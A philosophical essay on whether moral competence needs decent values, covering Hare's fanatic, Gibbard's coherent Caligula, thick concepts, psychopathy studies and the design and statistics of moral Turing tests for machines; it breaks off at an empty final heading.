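Hare at first doubted that reasoning could lead everyone to decent values. In *Freedom and Reason*, he imagined showing a Nazi convincing documents that his own parents were Jews. Under Hare's method, the Nazi must consider whether he could accept his principle if he were the victim. Hare thought most Nazis couldn't, but a few might say, "All right, send me and my family to the camp." He called these people fanatics because they put an ideal above everyone's interests, including their own. He thought they were rare but admitted that his method couldn't refute them.

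Hare tried again with a new argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He claims that if he fully knows how much a woman wants to escape the camp, he will now want just as strongly to escape in the imagined case where he is in her position and has her desires. A perfect moral thinker, whom he calls an archangel, would do this for everyone affected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the archangel therefore treats everyone's preferences as an ideally prudent person treats her own, and tries to satisfy them as far as possible.

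For example, suppose the zealot wants to drive out a family of four, and his desire has a strength of 10. Each of them wants to stay with a strength of 8. Once he fully represents their desires, he also has a combined desire of 32 that they stay. If he still wants to drive them out, either he hasn't fully represented what it would mean to them, or his own desire is far stronger than we supposed. Hare concludes that a fanatic who thinks clearly must have desires strong enough to outweigh those of all his victims combined, and that nobody has desires that strong.

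The arithmetic protects the family less than it seems to. If sixty townspeople also want them gone, each with a strength of only 1, the total against them rises to 70. Hare accepted that his theory would then favour the town, but he thought that such cases existed only in philosophers' imaginations and that people should be brought up to reject such conclusions. If Hare is right about how good reasoners think, they would agree with one another, but whether they would be decent depends partly on how many people want something cruel.

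It is also doubtful that fully knowing a desire means coming to share it, even for an imagined case. A man trying to stop drinking may know from experience exactly how badly he will want a whisky on Friday night, yet now want someone to lock the cabinet and ignore his pleas. The zealot could say the same about imagining himself as a foreigner begging at the gate. Hare might reply that the drinker does share Friday's craving but weighs it against his other desires. But some drinkers give the craving no weight at all, and they don't seem to know any less about it.

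Elstein's *Prescriptions and Universalizability* defends the most ambitious form of Hare's theory, in which his account of moral language, his Kantian method and his utilitarian conclusions all depend on one another. If Elstein is right, the fanatic can't use "ought" properly while ignoring how many people he hurts and how much. But the fanatic originally seemed to be using "ought" properly, and Hare himself had thought he was.

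### The coherent Caligula

The fanatic at least has an ideal that he would suffer for. In *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Korsgaard's book, the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1999) imagined someone worse, an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor traditionally remembered as a sadist. This Caligula aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. He understands exactly what he is doing to them, his aims don't conflict, and he makes no mistakes in working out how to achieve them. Unlike Wolf's JoJo, who tortures on a whim, he acts on a settled plan.

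Caligula can accept much of Korsgaard's argument. He acts for reasons, and he may value himself highly. He must hear his victims' pleas as more than noise, or he wouldn't enjoy them. He agrees that the pleas give his victims a reason to want him to stop, and that is part of why he continues. When a prisoner asks how he would like it, he says that he would hate it and that his own torturer would have every reason to carry on. If he is making a mistake, it must be denying that the prisoner's reasons are also reasons for him, but whether they are is the disputed step in Korsgaard's argument. Gibbard doesn't object to her move from what acting commits us to believing to what we then affirm, but that move doesn't help unless acting commits Caligula to valuing other people.

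Some philosophers argue that a perfectly informed Caligula is impossible. To understand a prisoner's suffering fully, they say, he must represent how it feels, not just know that she is in agony and will do anything to end it. Suffering partly consists in minding what one feels. If he enjoyed the experience he was representing, it would be less awful than hers, so he would have represented it inaccurately. They conclude that anyone who fully understands suffering and takes any attitude to it must be against it.

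This claim resembles Hare's claim about preferences but is stronger, and it faces a similar difficulty. Perhaps nobody can enjoy their own suffering without making it less bad. It doesn't follow that enjoying someone else's suffering distorts it, since a victim's agony doesn't lessen when Caligula enjoys it. The argument works only if understanding her agony requires him to feel something like it himself, and it isn't clear that it does. We don't usually say that a historian misunderstands a soldier's terror because she is calm while she writes about it. If understanding does require a similar feeling, many decent people don't fully understand suffering either, and Caligula might lack the same understanding and still reason as well as they do.

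Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that such characters are possible. The title refers to Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational because it draws an arbitrary line between pains that are otherwise alike.

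Street thinks we are too quick to agree, because we haven't imagined the man in enough detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one version of the story in which his preferences change at midnight, and he wakes on Tuesday horrified by the operation he has booked. His earlier selves are then plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer, which would be a serious conflict. A man who still didn't mind when Tuesday came would have no such conflict. He would be very strange, and perhaps not recognisably human, but it is harder to say what mistake he is making.

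Caligula seems irrational partly because the cruel people we know of are frightened, vain or confused, and we picture one of them. Street believes what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from his own values and the facts, so a Caligula whose values were really coherent would have no reason to stop being cruel. We would still have excellent reasons to stop him, since those depend on our values. She thinks it unlikely that any real person is so coherent in his cruelty.

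A moral realist can accept that a coherent Caligula is possible and still insist that he is wrong. Street asks how we know that we aren't in his position. She thinks we would be extraordinarily lucky to have the true set of values among all the possible coherent ones, like someone holding the winning lottery ticket. *moral lottery* (2011) replies that we know each ticket has an equal chance of winning because we know how lotteries work, and that nothing similar requires us to think Caligula's values are as likely to be true as ours. This reply seems fair, but the realist still has to rely on her own values when she judges which are likely to be true, as the decent person had to when she wondered about her upbringing.

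### Williams on reasons and motives

Bernard Williams thought that arguments like Korsgaard's require more of reasoning than it can do. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he held that a person has a reason to do something only if he could conclude that he should do it by deliberating soundly from motives he already has. These motives include loyalties, projects and habits of feeling as well as desires. Deliberation can also correct false beliefs. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic may be about to mix petrol with tonic, thinking the petrol is gin. Williams says the man has no reason to drink the mixture, because his desire for it rests on a false belief.

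Williams later described a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call him ungrateful, selfish and brutal, and we may be right. If he loves her after all, or wants his children to respect him, he may have a reason to be kinder that he hasn't noticed. But if he has no motive that could lead him, through deliberation, to treat her better, Williams thought it was a mistake to say he has a reason to do so. Saying so would express our wish that he were different.

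Williams's main argument for this, as Kogelmann notes, is that a reason must be able to explain what someone does. If the husband has a reason to be kind, he must be able to be kind *for that reason*. A reason with no connection to anything he cares about couldn't move him. He might come to care through therapy, religious conversion or a bad fright, but then something other than reasoning would have changed him.

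This argument doesn't by itself show that Caligula is possible. If Kant was right that anyone who can deliberate at all can arrive at respect for other people, then every reasoner already has what he needs to get there, and Williams could agree that Caligula has a reason to stop. Williams didn't believe this about human beings, but his account of reasons doesn't rule it out. On that account, someone who expects good reasoning to improve everyone has to find a line of reasoning that starts from Caligula's own motives and leads him to care about his victims.

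### Whether cruel people are mistaken

Cruel people often have their facts wrong. Nazi propaganda heavily used *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery about a supposed Jewish plot to rule the world, and defenders of slavery often said that slaves were content. If such beliefs caused the cruelty, correcting them should reduce it.

But the causation may run the other way. A slaveholder who needs to feel justified has a motive to believe that slaves are happy, and if someone disproves it, he can justify slavery by the Bible or the price of cotton instead. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to correct people's false beliefs and see whether they became kinder, and whether the change lasted once someone offered them a new excuse. Some cruelty also involves no obvious factual error, since a man who beats his wife to frighten her may be right that it frightens her.

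Inconsistency is also common among decent people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that people's responses to imaginary moral cases, including those of professional philosophers, depend on arbitrary things like the order in which they read the cases. Finding contradictions in a torturer's beliefs therefore wouldn't show that the contradictions made him a torturer. We would need to know that he had more of them than other people, or that noticing them would lead him to give up torture rather than something else.

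People can also resolve an inconsistency by giving up the better of two conflicting views. Speaking to SS officers at Posen in 1943, Himmler complained that every German seemed to know one decent Jew who ought to be spared. Those Germans were inconsistent, and Himmler wanted them to give up the exception. On Bennett's reading, Huck Finn would likewise have been more consistent if he had turned Jim in.

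A good deal of cruelty probably depends on false beliefs, but it is less clear how much would remain without them. If people who get their facts right and think carefully are nearly always decent, then anyone choosing an adviser can treat good reasoning as good evidence of decent values.

Showing that every tyrant in history was muddled wouldn't settle whether a coherent Caligula, someone cruel but not muddled, is possible. Similarly, people may never have played a game of chess without a mistake, but that doesn't tell us whether White would win if both sides played perfectly. Finding a real tyrant whose reasoning looked flawless wouldn't help much either, because we could have missed a mistake.

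To show that Caligula is impossible, someone would have to identify a rule of good reasoning that he must break, and explain why it is a rule of reasoning without assuming that other people's suffering matters. Korsgaard's fifth step and Hare's claim about preferences both attempt this, and neither seems to succeed. A better argument might turn up, so this doesn't prove that he is possible. Until one does, he counts as morally competent on the formal view if he makes moral judgments at all, though he might not make any. The zealot does make them, and nobody has found a mistake in his reasoning either.

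## Can someone use moral concepts well without sharing the values in them?

On the formal view, moral competence is a skill that works on any values, so competent people should be able to apply it to values they don't hold. A utilitarian teacher does this when she marks a Catholic student's essay, and researchers ask for something similar when they tell a language model to reason within an assigned ethical theory. If defenders of the formal view said instead that people reason well only from their own values, they would have to accept that the teacher couldn't tell whether the essay was any good.

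The difficulty comes from thick concepts, such as "cruel", "brave" and "treacherous", which both describe and evaluate. Thin concepts such as "wrong" evaluate but describe almost nothing. Someone who hears only that Tom's remark was wrong can't tell whether it was a lie, a blasphemy or a leaked secret, but if she hears that it was cruel, she can guess that it hurt somebody where they were vulnerable. Much everyday moral talk uses thick concepts, so anyone who wants to reason from a community's values has to know what its members would call cruel. Hare thought that such words have a descriptive meaning, which anyone can learn, and that speakers also use them to commend or condemn whatever fits the description. If so, an outsider could learn the description and leave out the condemnation.

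### Learning "cruel" from a list

McDowell argued against this view in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). If description and evaluation could always be separated, he argued, an outsider could learn to predict which new actions a community would call by a thick term without even trying to understand what its members see in them. He doubted that this is always possible, because the actions may have nothing in common that anyone could state in neutral terms. Philosophers now call such a collection "shapeless". McDowell's example was a community's conception of a virtue, but the argument applies equally to "cruel".

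Suppose a visitor called Ines arrives in the decent person's town. She is clever and observant, but she doesn't understand why anyone cares what happens to other people. The townspeople tell her that whipping a tired horse, mocking a man's stammer to his face and locking a child in a dark cellar are cruel, but that pulling out a rotten tooth and making a hard tackle at football are not. Ines works out a rule that fits all five cases: an act is cruel if it hurts someone who neither benefits from it nor has agreed to it.

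Then Ines meets a case that isn't on the list. Some older boys clap and cheer whenever a lonely younger boy sings. He sings terribly but thinks they admire him, and he goes home happy every evening. Nobody is hurt, so by her rule this isn't cruel, but everyone in town says it is. She adds a clause about making fun of people without their knowledge. A week later, a man's friends secretly rehearse jokes about his cooking to tell at his birthday party. Her new rule counts this as cruel, but the townspeople think it is sweet. The decent person could judge both cases without a rule because she saw that the boys were using a child's wish for friends as entertainment, and that the man's friends were fond of him.

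Ines can keep adding clauses, but McDowell would expect her to keep making mistakes, much as he expected any list of rules for virtue to miss some cases. His argument doesn't prove that she must keep making them. People can't say how they tell their friends' faces apart, yet faces presumably differ in ways that someone could describe. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made a similar point in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new cases, so the examples must contain some pattern that they pick up. A defender of McDowell can answer that the learners share a way of responding to the examples, and that nobody without it would notice the pattern.

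McDowell also conceded that an outsider can predict a community's judgments without sharing its admiration, as long as she tries to make sense of that admiration. This concession matters a good deal for the formal view. His argument was aimed at someone like Ines, who treats the word as a sorting puzzle. The utilitarian teacher is different because she can see what her Catholic student cares about.

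### Williams's observer and Blackburn's reply

Williams developed this possibility in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the book that made the term "thick concept" familiar. He agreed with McDowell that nobody can learn such a concept by treating it as just an odd way of sorting neutral facts. But a sympathetic observer, such as an anthropologist, can use her imagination to understand why the people she studies care about the distinction. She can then report how they use the concept, anticipate what they will say about a new case, and even join in their discussions. She can do all this without adopting the concept herself, just as she can learn who counts as a witch without believing in witchcraft.

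Observers who are hostile to the values in a moral concept can also use it well. The decent person has lived beside the zealot for years and knows what he means by "disloyal". She can tell that he will think it disloyal to sell bread to a foreign family, and probably not disloyal to overcharge them for it. She thinks he is wrong about what people owe one another, but she can still follow his use of the word.

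If Williams is right, the formal view has most of the support it needs. But his observer may rely on values of her own that resemble the ones she is studying. An atheist historian can work out what the Puritans would have found blasphemous by thinking about how he would feel if someone defaced his mother's grave. Similarly, the decent person values loyalty, though not the zealot's kind. Ines has no comparable values to draw on, so we can't tell from Williams's account whether someone with no concern for others could follow a morality based on such concern.

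Simon Blackburn, who thinks that moral judgments express attitudes, answered McDowell in the same 1981 volume. He accepted that thick concepts may be shapeless but denied that this undermined his view. People laugh at both puns and pratfalls, which have little in common apart from that. If we group things by our attitude to them, we should expect the group to look like a jumble to anyone who ignores the attitude. Blackburn can therefore say that cruelty consists of various ordinary features of actions plus our reaction to them, even if nobody can list the features in advance.

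In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn added that we need to separate description from attitude to criticise people. His example was men who call women "cute". They are responding to certain features, such as seeming childlike and unthreatening, with a kind of approval. A critic wants to say that these features don't deserve that approval, but she can't if seeing them properly means approving of them. The example also supports the formal view, since women who hate the word are often very good at predicting who will be called cute.

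The reply about laughter helps Ines less. If cruel actions have nothing in common except our reactions to them, someone without those reactions has to predict what other people will feel, and perhaps she can. A theatrical agent with no sense of humour might learn from years of watching audiences which jokes will work, though he would probably have trouble with a new kind of comedian.

### What experiments could settle

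Part of this dispute is empirical. Researchers could teach people a thick concept from an unfamiliar community, give them new cases, and compare their answers with those of the community's members. They could test whether people who reject the community's values do worse than people who merely haven't heard of them, and whether people who feel little for others do worse still. They could also check how well a neutral description of the concept, however long, predicts the members' answers.

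No result would settle other parts of the dispute. Even if Ines eventually got every case right, Blackburn and McDowell could still disagree about whether cruelty is a feature of the world, and philosophers could still ask whether she understood cruelty or only knew how other people use the word.

People with psychopathy are the closest real-life match for Ines. They tend to be charming, dishonest and impulsive, and to feel little empathy or guilt. Most experiments on them have tested whether they can tell moral wrongs from merely conventional ones. That ability is cruder than extending "cruel" to new cases, but it bears on whether someone can follow a morality without caring about the people it protects.

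### Blair's experiment

The experiments use versions of Turiel's test, which children usually pass by their fourth birthday, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Children who pass think that hitting someone would be wrong whatever the teacher said, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if she allowed it.

The psychologist James Blair expected psychopaths to have trouble distinguishing acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them. Most people find it unpleasant to see someone in distress, and he thought this reaction is how they come to treat harmful acts as wrong regardless of the rules. Someone without this reaction would know that hitting and talking in class are both forbidden but wouldn't see a difference in kind between them.

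In 1995 he tested ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter, using eight stories about schoolchildren. Dolan and Fullam (2010) used the same stories and list them in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*. In the four moral stories, a child hits another child, knocks one over, takes someone's bag or smashes the school piano. In the four conventional ones, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission, and another turns his back on the teacher. In Dolan and Fullam's version, the interviewer asks whether each act is OK, how bad it is from 1 to 10, why it is bad, and whether it would be OK if the teacher said anybody could do it.

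The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do. The psychopaths treated the two kinds of act alike and were less likely to mention the victim's welfare. This looks like the failure Blair predicted, but someone who thinks hitting is wrong only because of the rules should say it becomes acceptable once the teacher allows it. Blair's psychopaths said instead that talking in class would still be wrong even if the teacher allowed it.

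Blair thought the psychopaths were trying to look reformed to get out sooner. If he was right, their answers don't tell us directly what they believed. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, mentions another reading, that psychopaths regard every rule as moral. They might also have seen the difference between moral rules and other rules and hidden it.

### Why a forced choice changed the result

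Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove offenders' incentive to look strict. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked the prisoners to say which.

An inmate who wants to impress people can answer "still wrong" to all eight of Blair's stories. He then gets the four moral stories right and the four conventional ones wrong, so he seems unable to tell them apart even if he can. If he has to choose exactly four stories as still wrong, he can't do this, and his choices have to show whether he knows the difference. There are 70 ways to choose four stories out of eight, so someone guessing would get them all right about once in 70 attempts.

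In Aharoni's study, an offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. Their experiment seems better than Blair's because it had more than five times as many offenders and a format that is harder to manipulate.

Levy objects that the new instructions also changed the question. Blair asked offenders what they themselves thought was wrong, while the new instructions in effect asked them to predict what most people think. An anthropologist can do that for a society whose morality she rejects. Levy adds that the instructions made the task easier. An offender who is sure about seven of the eight stories can work out the last one, because he knows how many belong in each category.

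If Levy is right, the result is weak evidence about what psychopaths believe, but it better supports the formal view, which requires only that people can follow values they don't hold. An offender who sorts the acts as most people would, without seeing why anyone minds, is doing part of what Williams's observer does, and with less sympathy than Williams thought necessary.

But Levy also reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the offenders' performance, so many of them may have worked out the answers from the way other people talk. Levy adds that although the total psychopathy score didn't predict performance, offenders who scored higher on the part measuring emotional deficits did worse. Perhaps intelligence can only partly replace feeling on this task.

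The acts were also familiar. Anyone who has been to school has often heard that hitting is worse than talking in class, so a person may pass this test from memory, as Ines could have done with her list, even if he can't judge an unfamiliar case.

### Doubts about the distinction itself

All of this matters less if Turiel's test doesn't pick out moral judgments. Turiel took its main features from philosophers' disputed definitions of morality. Someone can believe that acts are wrong because God forbids them, which makes all morality depend on an authority, without being confused about what morality is. Levy also points out that many nonmoral facts don't depend on authority either. For example, a teacher can't make a ham sandwich vegetarian by saying that it is.

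The features don't always go together. According to the encyclopedia, two groups of researchers asked about adult wrongs such as slavery, whipping and rape, and got answers that differed considerably from the schoolyard pattern, though other researchers have challenged their methods. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker found that when they matched moral and conventional acts for seriousness, children no longer distinguished them. Blair's test also asked about seriousness, and the philosopher David Shoemaker thinks this makes its results hard to interpret.

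Emotion may also partly explain how people respond to the test. Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water glass before drinking from it. They treated this more like hitting than like wearing pyjamas to school, even if the host had allowed it. Nichols concluded that the test picks out rules backed by strong feelings, including disgust. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71 per cent of people thought the spitting affected the other guests badly, so they may have been thinking about harm. If Nichols is right, a psychopath who fails the test may lack the feelings behind some rules without being confused about morality in particular.

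Cultures also seem to differ in which acts they treat as moral wrongs. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar thought it a serious moral offence for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel replied that the Hindus believed these acts would keep the father's soul from salvation, so they were objecting to a harm. Later researchers found that some people treat acts as moral wrongs even when they say nobody is harmed.

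Stich (2024), in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem*, argues that Turiel and his critics were partly arguing about different things. Shweder's questionnaire asked whether an act was a sin and whether someone should stop or punish the person who did it. Turiel's colleagues say that punishment has nothing to do with whether a wrong is moral or conventional. If researchers don't agree on what a moral judgment is, a psychopath's score on one version of the test can't show that he is unable to make moral judgments. The philosopher Victor Kumar holds that Blair's results show that psychopaths lack a full grasp of moral concepts, but not that they lack any grasp of them.

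### What later studies found

Dolan and Fullam gave Blair's stories to 115 teenage boys in custody in north-west England and partly reproduced his results. When the usual rules applied, boys with high psychopathy scores distinguished the two kinds of act as well as the others did. When the teacher allowed the acts, they did so less well than boys with middling scores. They also tended to think both kinds of act more permissible than low scorers did, whereas Blair's adults had been unusually strict. Staff at the institutions couldn't see the boys' answers, so they had less reason to try to look reformed. This fits Blair's suspicion about his own sample, though the boys were also much younger.

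An article published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that young offenders with psychopathic traits show a wider range of oddities in moral reasoning than adults with such traits do. The reason is unclear. The adults may have learned to give acceptable answers, or their reasoning may have matured. If they had slowly worked out a morality that they don't feel, that would support the formal view, but researchers would need to follow the same people for years to find out.

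Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld's *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2016) combined 23 studies covering 4,376 people. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.10 with poorer reasoning on tests based on Kohlberg's stages, so it accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in those scores. It had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas about killing one person to save several, which is less than 3 per cent of the variation. The answers classed as unusual showed more readiness to kill the one, which a utilitarian would often count as right. Marshall, Watts and colleagues' *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (2017), a study of 191 students, found a somewhat stronger correlation of 0.29 between poorer reasoning and one group of traits, being selfish, uncaring and manipulative.

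Maaike Cima and colleagues argued that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care, after finding that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), psychopathic traits affected what students said they would do, but not what they thought was right. Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed the research in 2013 and found that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgments seemed subtle, much more so than their behaviour would suggest.

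Other evidence suggests that psychopathic traits do affect some moral judgments. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. When participants were asked separately about physically harming people and about distressing them, psychopathic traits did affect some of their judgments. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some people what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in how well they understand other people's. If so, "they know but don't care" is too simple, although the participants were American online workers, and probably few of them were much like Blair's offenders.

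### What each result would mean

If people who cared nothing for others were as good as anyone at spotting cruelty in unfamiliar cases and reasoning about it, this would favour the formal view by showing that the skill can exist without the values. It wouldn't refute the substantive view, because someone can grasp that an act is wrong without caring. But it would count against any version of that view, such as McDowell's, on which people detect what morality requires through a sensitivity that includes concern.

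If such people kept failing, however clever they were and however much they practised, this would favour the substantive or mixed view. A defender of the formal view might say that they lacked information rather than skill, like a colour-blind decorator who can plan a room well once someone tells him what colour everything is. But this comparison doesn't help much with thick concepts, because once someone has told Ines that the clapping is cruel, she has little left to work out.

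The evidence so far suggests that people who care little about others can usually recognise familiar wrongs, though perhaps less reliably if their emotional deficits are severe. None of these studies had them apply a thick concept to a case as unfamiliar as the boy who sings, so McDowell's claim about new cases is still largely untested.

Even if psychopaths clearly failed, we would learn little about the zealot, because he isn't indifferent to people. If the lonely boy came from the zealot's own town, the zealot would probably see that the clapping was cruel as quickly as the decent person did. If the boy were foreign, the zealot could still predict that she would call it cruel, and might understand exactly why, but he would refuse to use the word himself.

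## What a moral Turing test would show on each view

If the zealot can predict what the decent person would call cruel, he can also talk as though he agreed with her. Someone who spent an evening with him might conclude that he would shelter anyone who came to his door. A moral Turing test puts a machine in the same position, because judges observe only what it says about right and wrong.

### From Turing's game to the moral tests

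Alan Turing based his test on a game played by three people. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, describes how an interrogator exchanges printed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the man, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked how a computer would do in a game like this, instead of asking whether machines can think, a question he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, explains that definitions of thinking vary too much for anyone to answer that question, but people can find out whether a computer fools an interrogator by playing the game.

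Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version of the Turing test in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000) to "bypass disagreements about ethical standards". Judges talk only about morality with two respondents, one of them a machine, and the machine counts as a moral agent if the judges can't identify it more often than by chance. A Kantian and a utilitarian could both be judges even though they would disagree about the correct answers, because they only have to say which respondent is the machine.

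A moral agent need not be morally good. Swindlers and zealots are moral agents because they can do wrong and be held responsible for it. A machine that perfectly imitated a zealot would pass a moral Turing test, since zealots are human. Even taken at face value, then, a pass would show only that the machine is the kind of thing that can be good or bad at morality.

Allen and his colleagues saw problems with their moral Turing test. The Russian philosopher Антипов (2025), in *Моральный тест Тьюринга в оптиках нормализации отношения к ИИ*, notes that it mainly checks reasoning, which suits Kantians better than people who care about what an agent does. It also makes human beings the standard, so a machine could fail because its answers were better than a person's. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, point out that this standard is also too low, because a machine that only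 matched people would make as many mistakes as they do, and anyone who depends on a robot for her safety will want fewer.

In the comparative version, judges instead read pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a person and one by a machine, without details that would show which is which. They say whether one action is less moral than the other, and the machine passes if they don't choose its actions as less moral significantly more often than the person's. For example, one might have told a dying patient's daughter the truth when she asked, while the other put her off until a doctor could come. Researchers can also run the comparison on written answers to moral questions.

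The comparative test gives up much of the original test's purpose because it brings back the moral disagreements that Allen and his colleagues had hoped to bypass. In the original test, "moral" only describes the subject of the conversation, whereas in the comparative test it means the opposite of "immoral". A judge can guess which respondent is a machine without having any opinion about telling the truth to relatives, but she needs one to say who behaved worse.

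### Judges who may be wrong

On the substantive view, a machine that passes the comparative test has shown that its answers suit its judges, but those answers may still be wrong. In the Hannibal of Twain's boyhood, a jury of townspeople would have repeatedly picked an abolitionist machine as the less moral one, and passed a machine that repeated the preacher's sermons defending slavery.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose eleven judges each correctly identify the worse of two answers 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time. But people who learned their morals from the same preacher tend to make mistakes on the same questions, and then eleven of them are hardly better than one. Researchers can recruit judges from several countries and traditions, which should remove some local errors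 but not those nearly everybody shares.

A machine wiser than its judges would do badly on the questions where it was wiser. In the comparative test it would seem callous or mad, and in the original test judges would identify it as the machine, because no human respondent would say such things. It might do better if it could explain its answers, since people sometimes learn from those with better judgment. But being taught feels much like being talked into something, and Jonathan Edwards could argue at length for eternal damnation. Letting a machine argue with its judges would give a wise machine a better chance, but it would also help one that was plausible and mistaken.

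Still, ordinary judges are reliable about many things. Almost anyone would notice the mistake if a machine recommended whipping a tired horse, and on the substantive view this would be good evidence that its values were wrong. A percentage can hide such evidence, because a machine that did slightly better than a person on 99 questions and recommended torture on the hundredth would still win 99% of the comparisons. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm want the comparative test to establish which agent is "unfailingly more moral", a much stricter standard than the one Allen and his colleagues set. Someone who cares about correct values should read the comparison the machine lost before looking at its score.

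### Unfamiliar values

A machine might rank any promise to the dead above any promise to the living. It could apply this principle to wills and graves, identify conflicts between two dead people's wishes, and revise its judgment when new information shows that a promise was never made. On the formal view, it may be an excellent moral reasoner. But few human respondents would give the same answer about whether a widow may break a deathbed promise in order to remarry, so judges would probably guess that it is the machine. In the comparative test, many judges would sincerely think it less moral than the human respondent.

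An invented example shows how much the choice of judges can matter. Judges pick either a machine's answer or a person's as the better one. Those who share the machine's values prefer its answers 70 per cent of the time, and the others prefer them 20 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of the judges share its values, the machine wins 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 per cent of the comparisons. If only 30 per cent share them, it wins 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20 = 35 per cent, although its reasoning is the same. It wins half the comparisons when 60 per cent of the judges share its values.

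Better reasoning might not keep a machine from failing the test. Suppose better reasoning raises a machine's win rate with every judge by ten percentage points, and worse reasoning lowers it by ten.

| Machine | Wins among judges who share its values | Wins among other judges | Judges who share its values | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 70% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| As described | 70% | 20% | 30% | 35% |
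| Better reasoner | 80% | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Worse reasoner | 60% | 10% | 80% | 50% |

The worse reasoner ties with the human before a friendly audience, while the better reasoner loses before an unfriendly one, so ranking them by the last column alone would put the worse reasoner first.

The number of comparisons matters too, because a machine fails only if judges pick it as the less moral of the two significantly more often than they pick the human. If it wins 35 comparisons out of 100, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a machine with an even chance of winning each comparison would do that badly only about 0.2 per cent of the time. If it wins 7 out of 20, which is also 35 per cent, such a machine would do at least that badly about 13 per cent of the time. By the usual standards this difference isn't significant, so the machine passes. Someone who wanted a machine to pass could therefore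 recruit fewer judges, or recruit judges who share its values.

To account for the audience's values, researchers could ask judges about them beforehand and report the 70 and the 20 separately, since these figures don't depend on how many judges of each kind take part. They could also pair the machine with a person who has the same values, for example a Catholic machine with a Catholic. A judge who dislikes Catholic ethics will then dislike both sets of answers for it, so any preference between them must come from something else, such as the reasoning or the prose. If nobody holds the machine's values, a good philosopher could argue from them, as the utilitarian teacher could for her Catholic student.

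This is probably the best form of the comparison on the formal view, but on the substantive view it discards the most important information, because a machine with the zealot's values could do as well as the zealot and pass.

### Scoring the reasoning alone

It would be simpler to tell judges to score only the reasoning and ignore whether they agree with the answer. The Catholic and the utilitarian do roughly this when they mark essays, but they have had years of practice, and Lind's findings suggest that most people would find it hard. Judges can also be swayed by who they think wrote the answer. According to Антипов's summary, *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) found that people disagreed with judgments they suspected were a machine's, even though they favoured the machine's justifications.

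Researchers could check whether the instruction works by giving judges the same kind of argument on both sides of a question. If a judge gives "most people here would approve" a high score when it supports her side and a low score when it doesn't, she isn't scoring reasoning alone. Excluding such judges would make the jury fairer, but it might also make it small and rather academic.

Even a perfectly fair jury would have to decide what counts as good reasoning. Suppose a respondent discusses the older boys who clap for the lonely singer but never mentions that the singer thinks they admire him. The argument contains no contradictions or false statements, but it omits the most important fact. A judge will notice the omission only if she understands why the clapping is cruel. If she may penalize only contradictions, factual errors and conclusions that don't follow, her scores will depend much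 less on her values, but she will have to give full marks to the essay about the letter Q.

A scoring scheme can contain values even when it ignores verdicts. *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* (2021) presents a Korean test about a household robot called Aimer, which looks after a boy with bad teeth. The boy tells Aimer to fetch him sweets, and later to bring him some that belong to the girl next door. Respondents who think Aimer should refuse to take the girl's sweets also say why. The answer that stealing isn't right reaches the top of three stages adapted from Kohlberg's, one stage above the answer that the boy's family doesn't want him to eat sweets. The questionnaire went to 422 primary-school pupils in Seoul, and a future healthcare robot was to pass if it answered much as they did.

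Both groups of respondents refuse to take the sweets, so their scores don't depend on the verdict. But a respondent who thinks a child's health matters more than who owns some sweets gets a lower stage for thinking so. The designers settled this disagreement about ethical standards in advance, whereas judges in the comparative test would each settle it for themselves. Someone also has to decide which considerations earn points in more recent rubrics for scoring language models' reasons.

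### Checking a minimum

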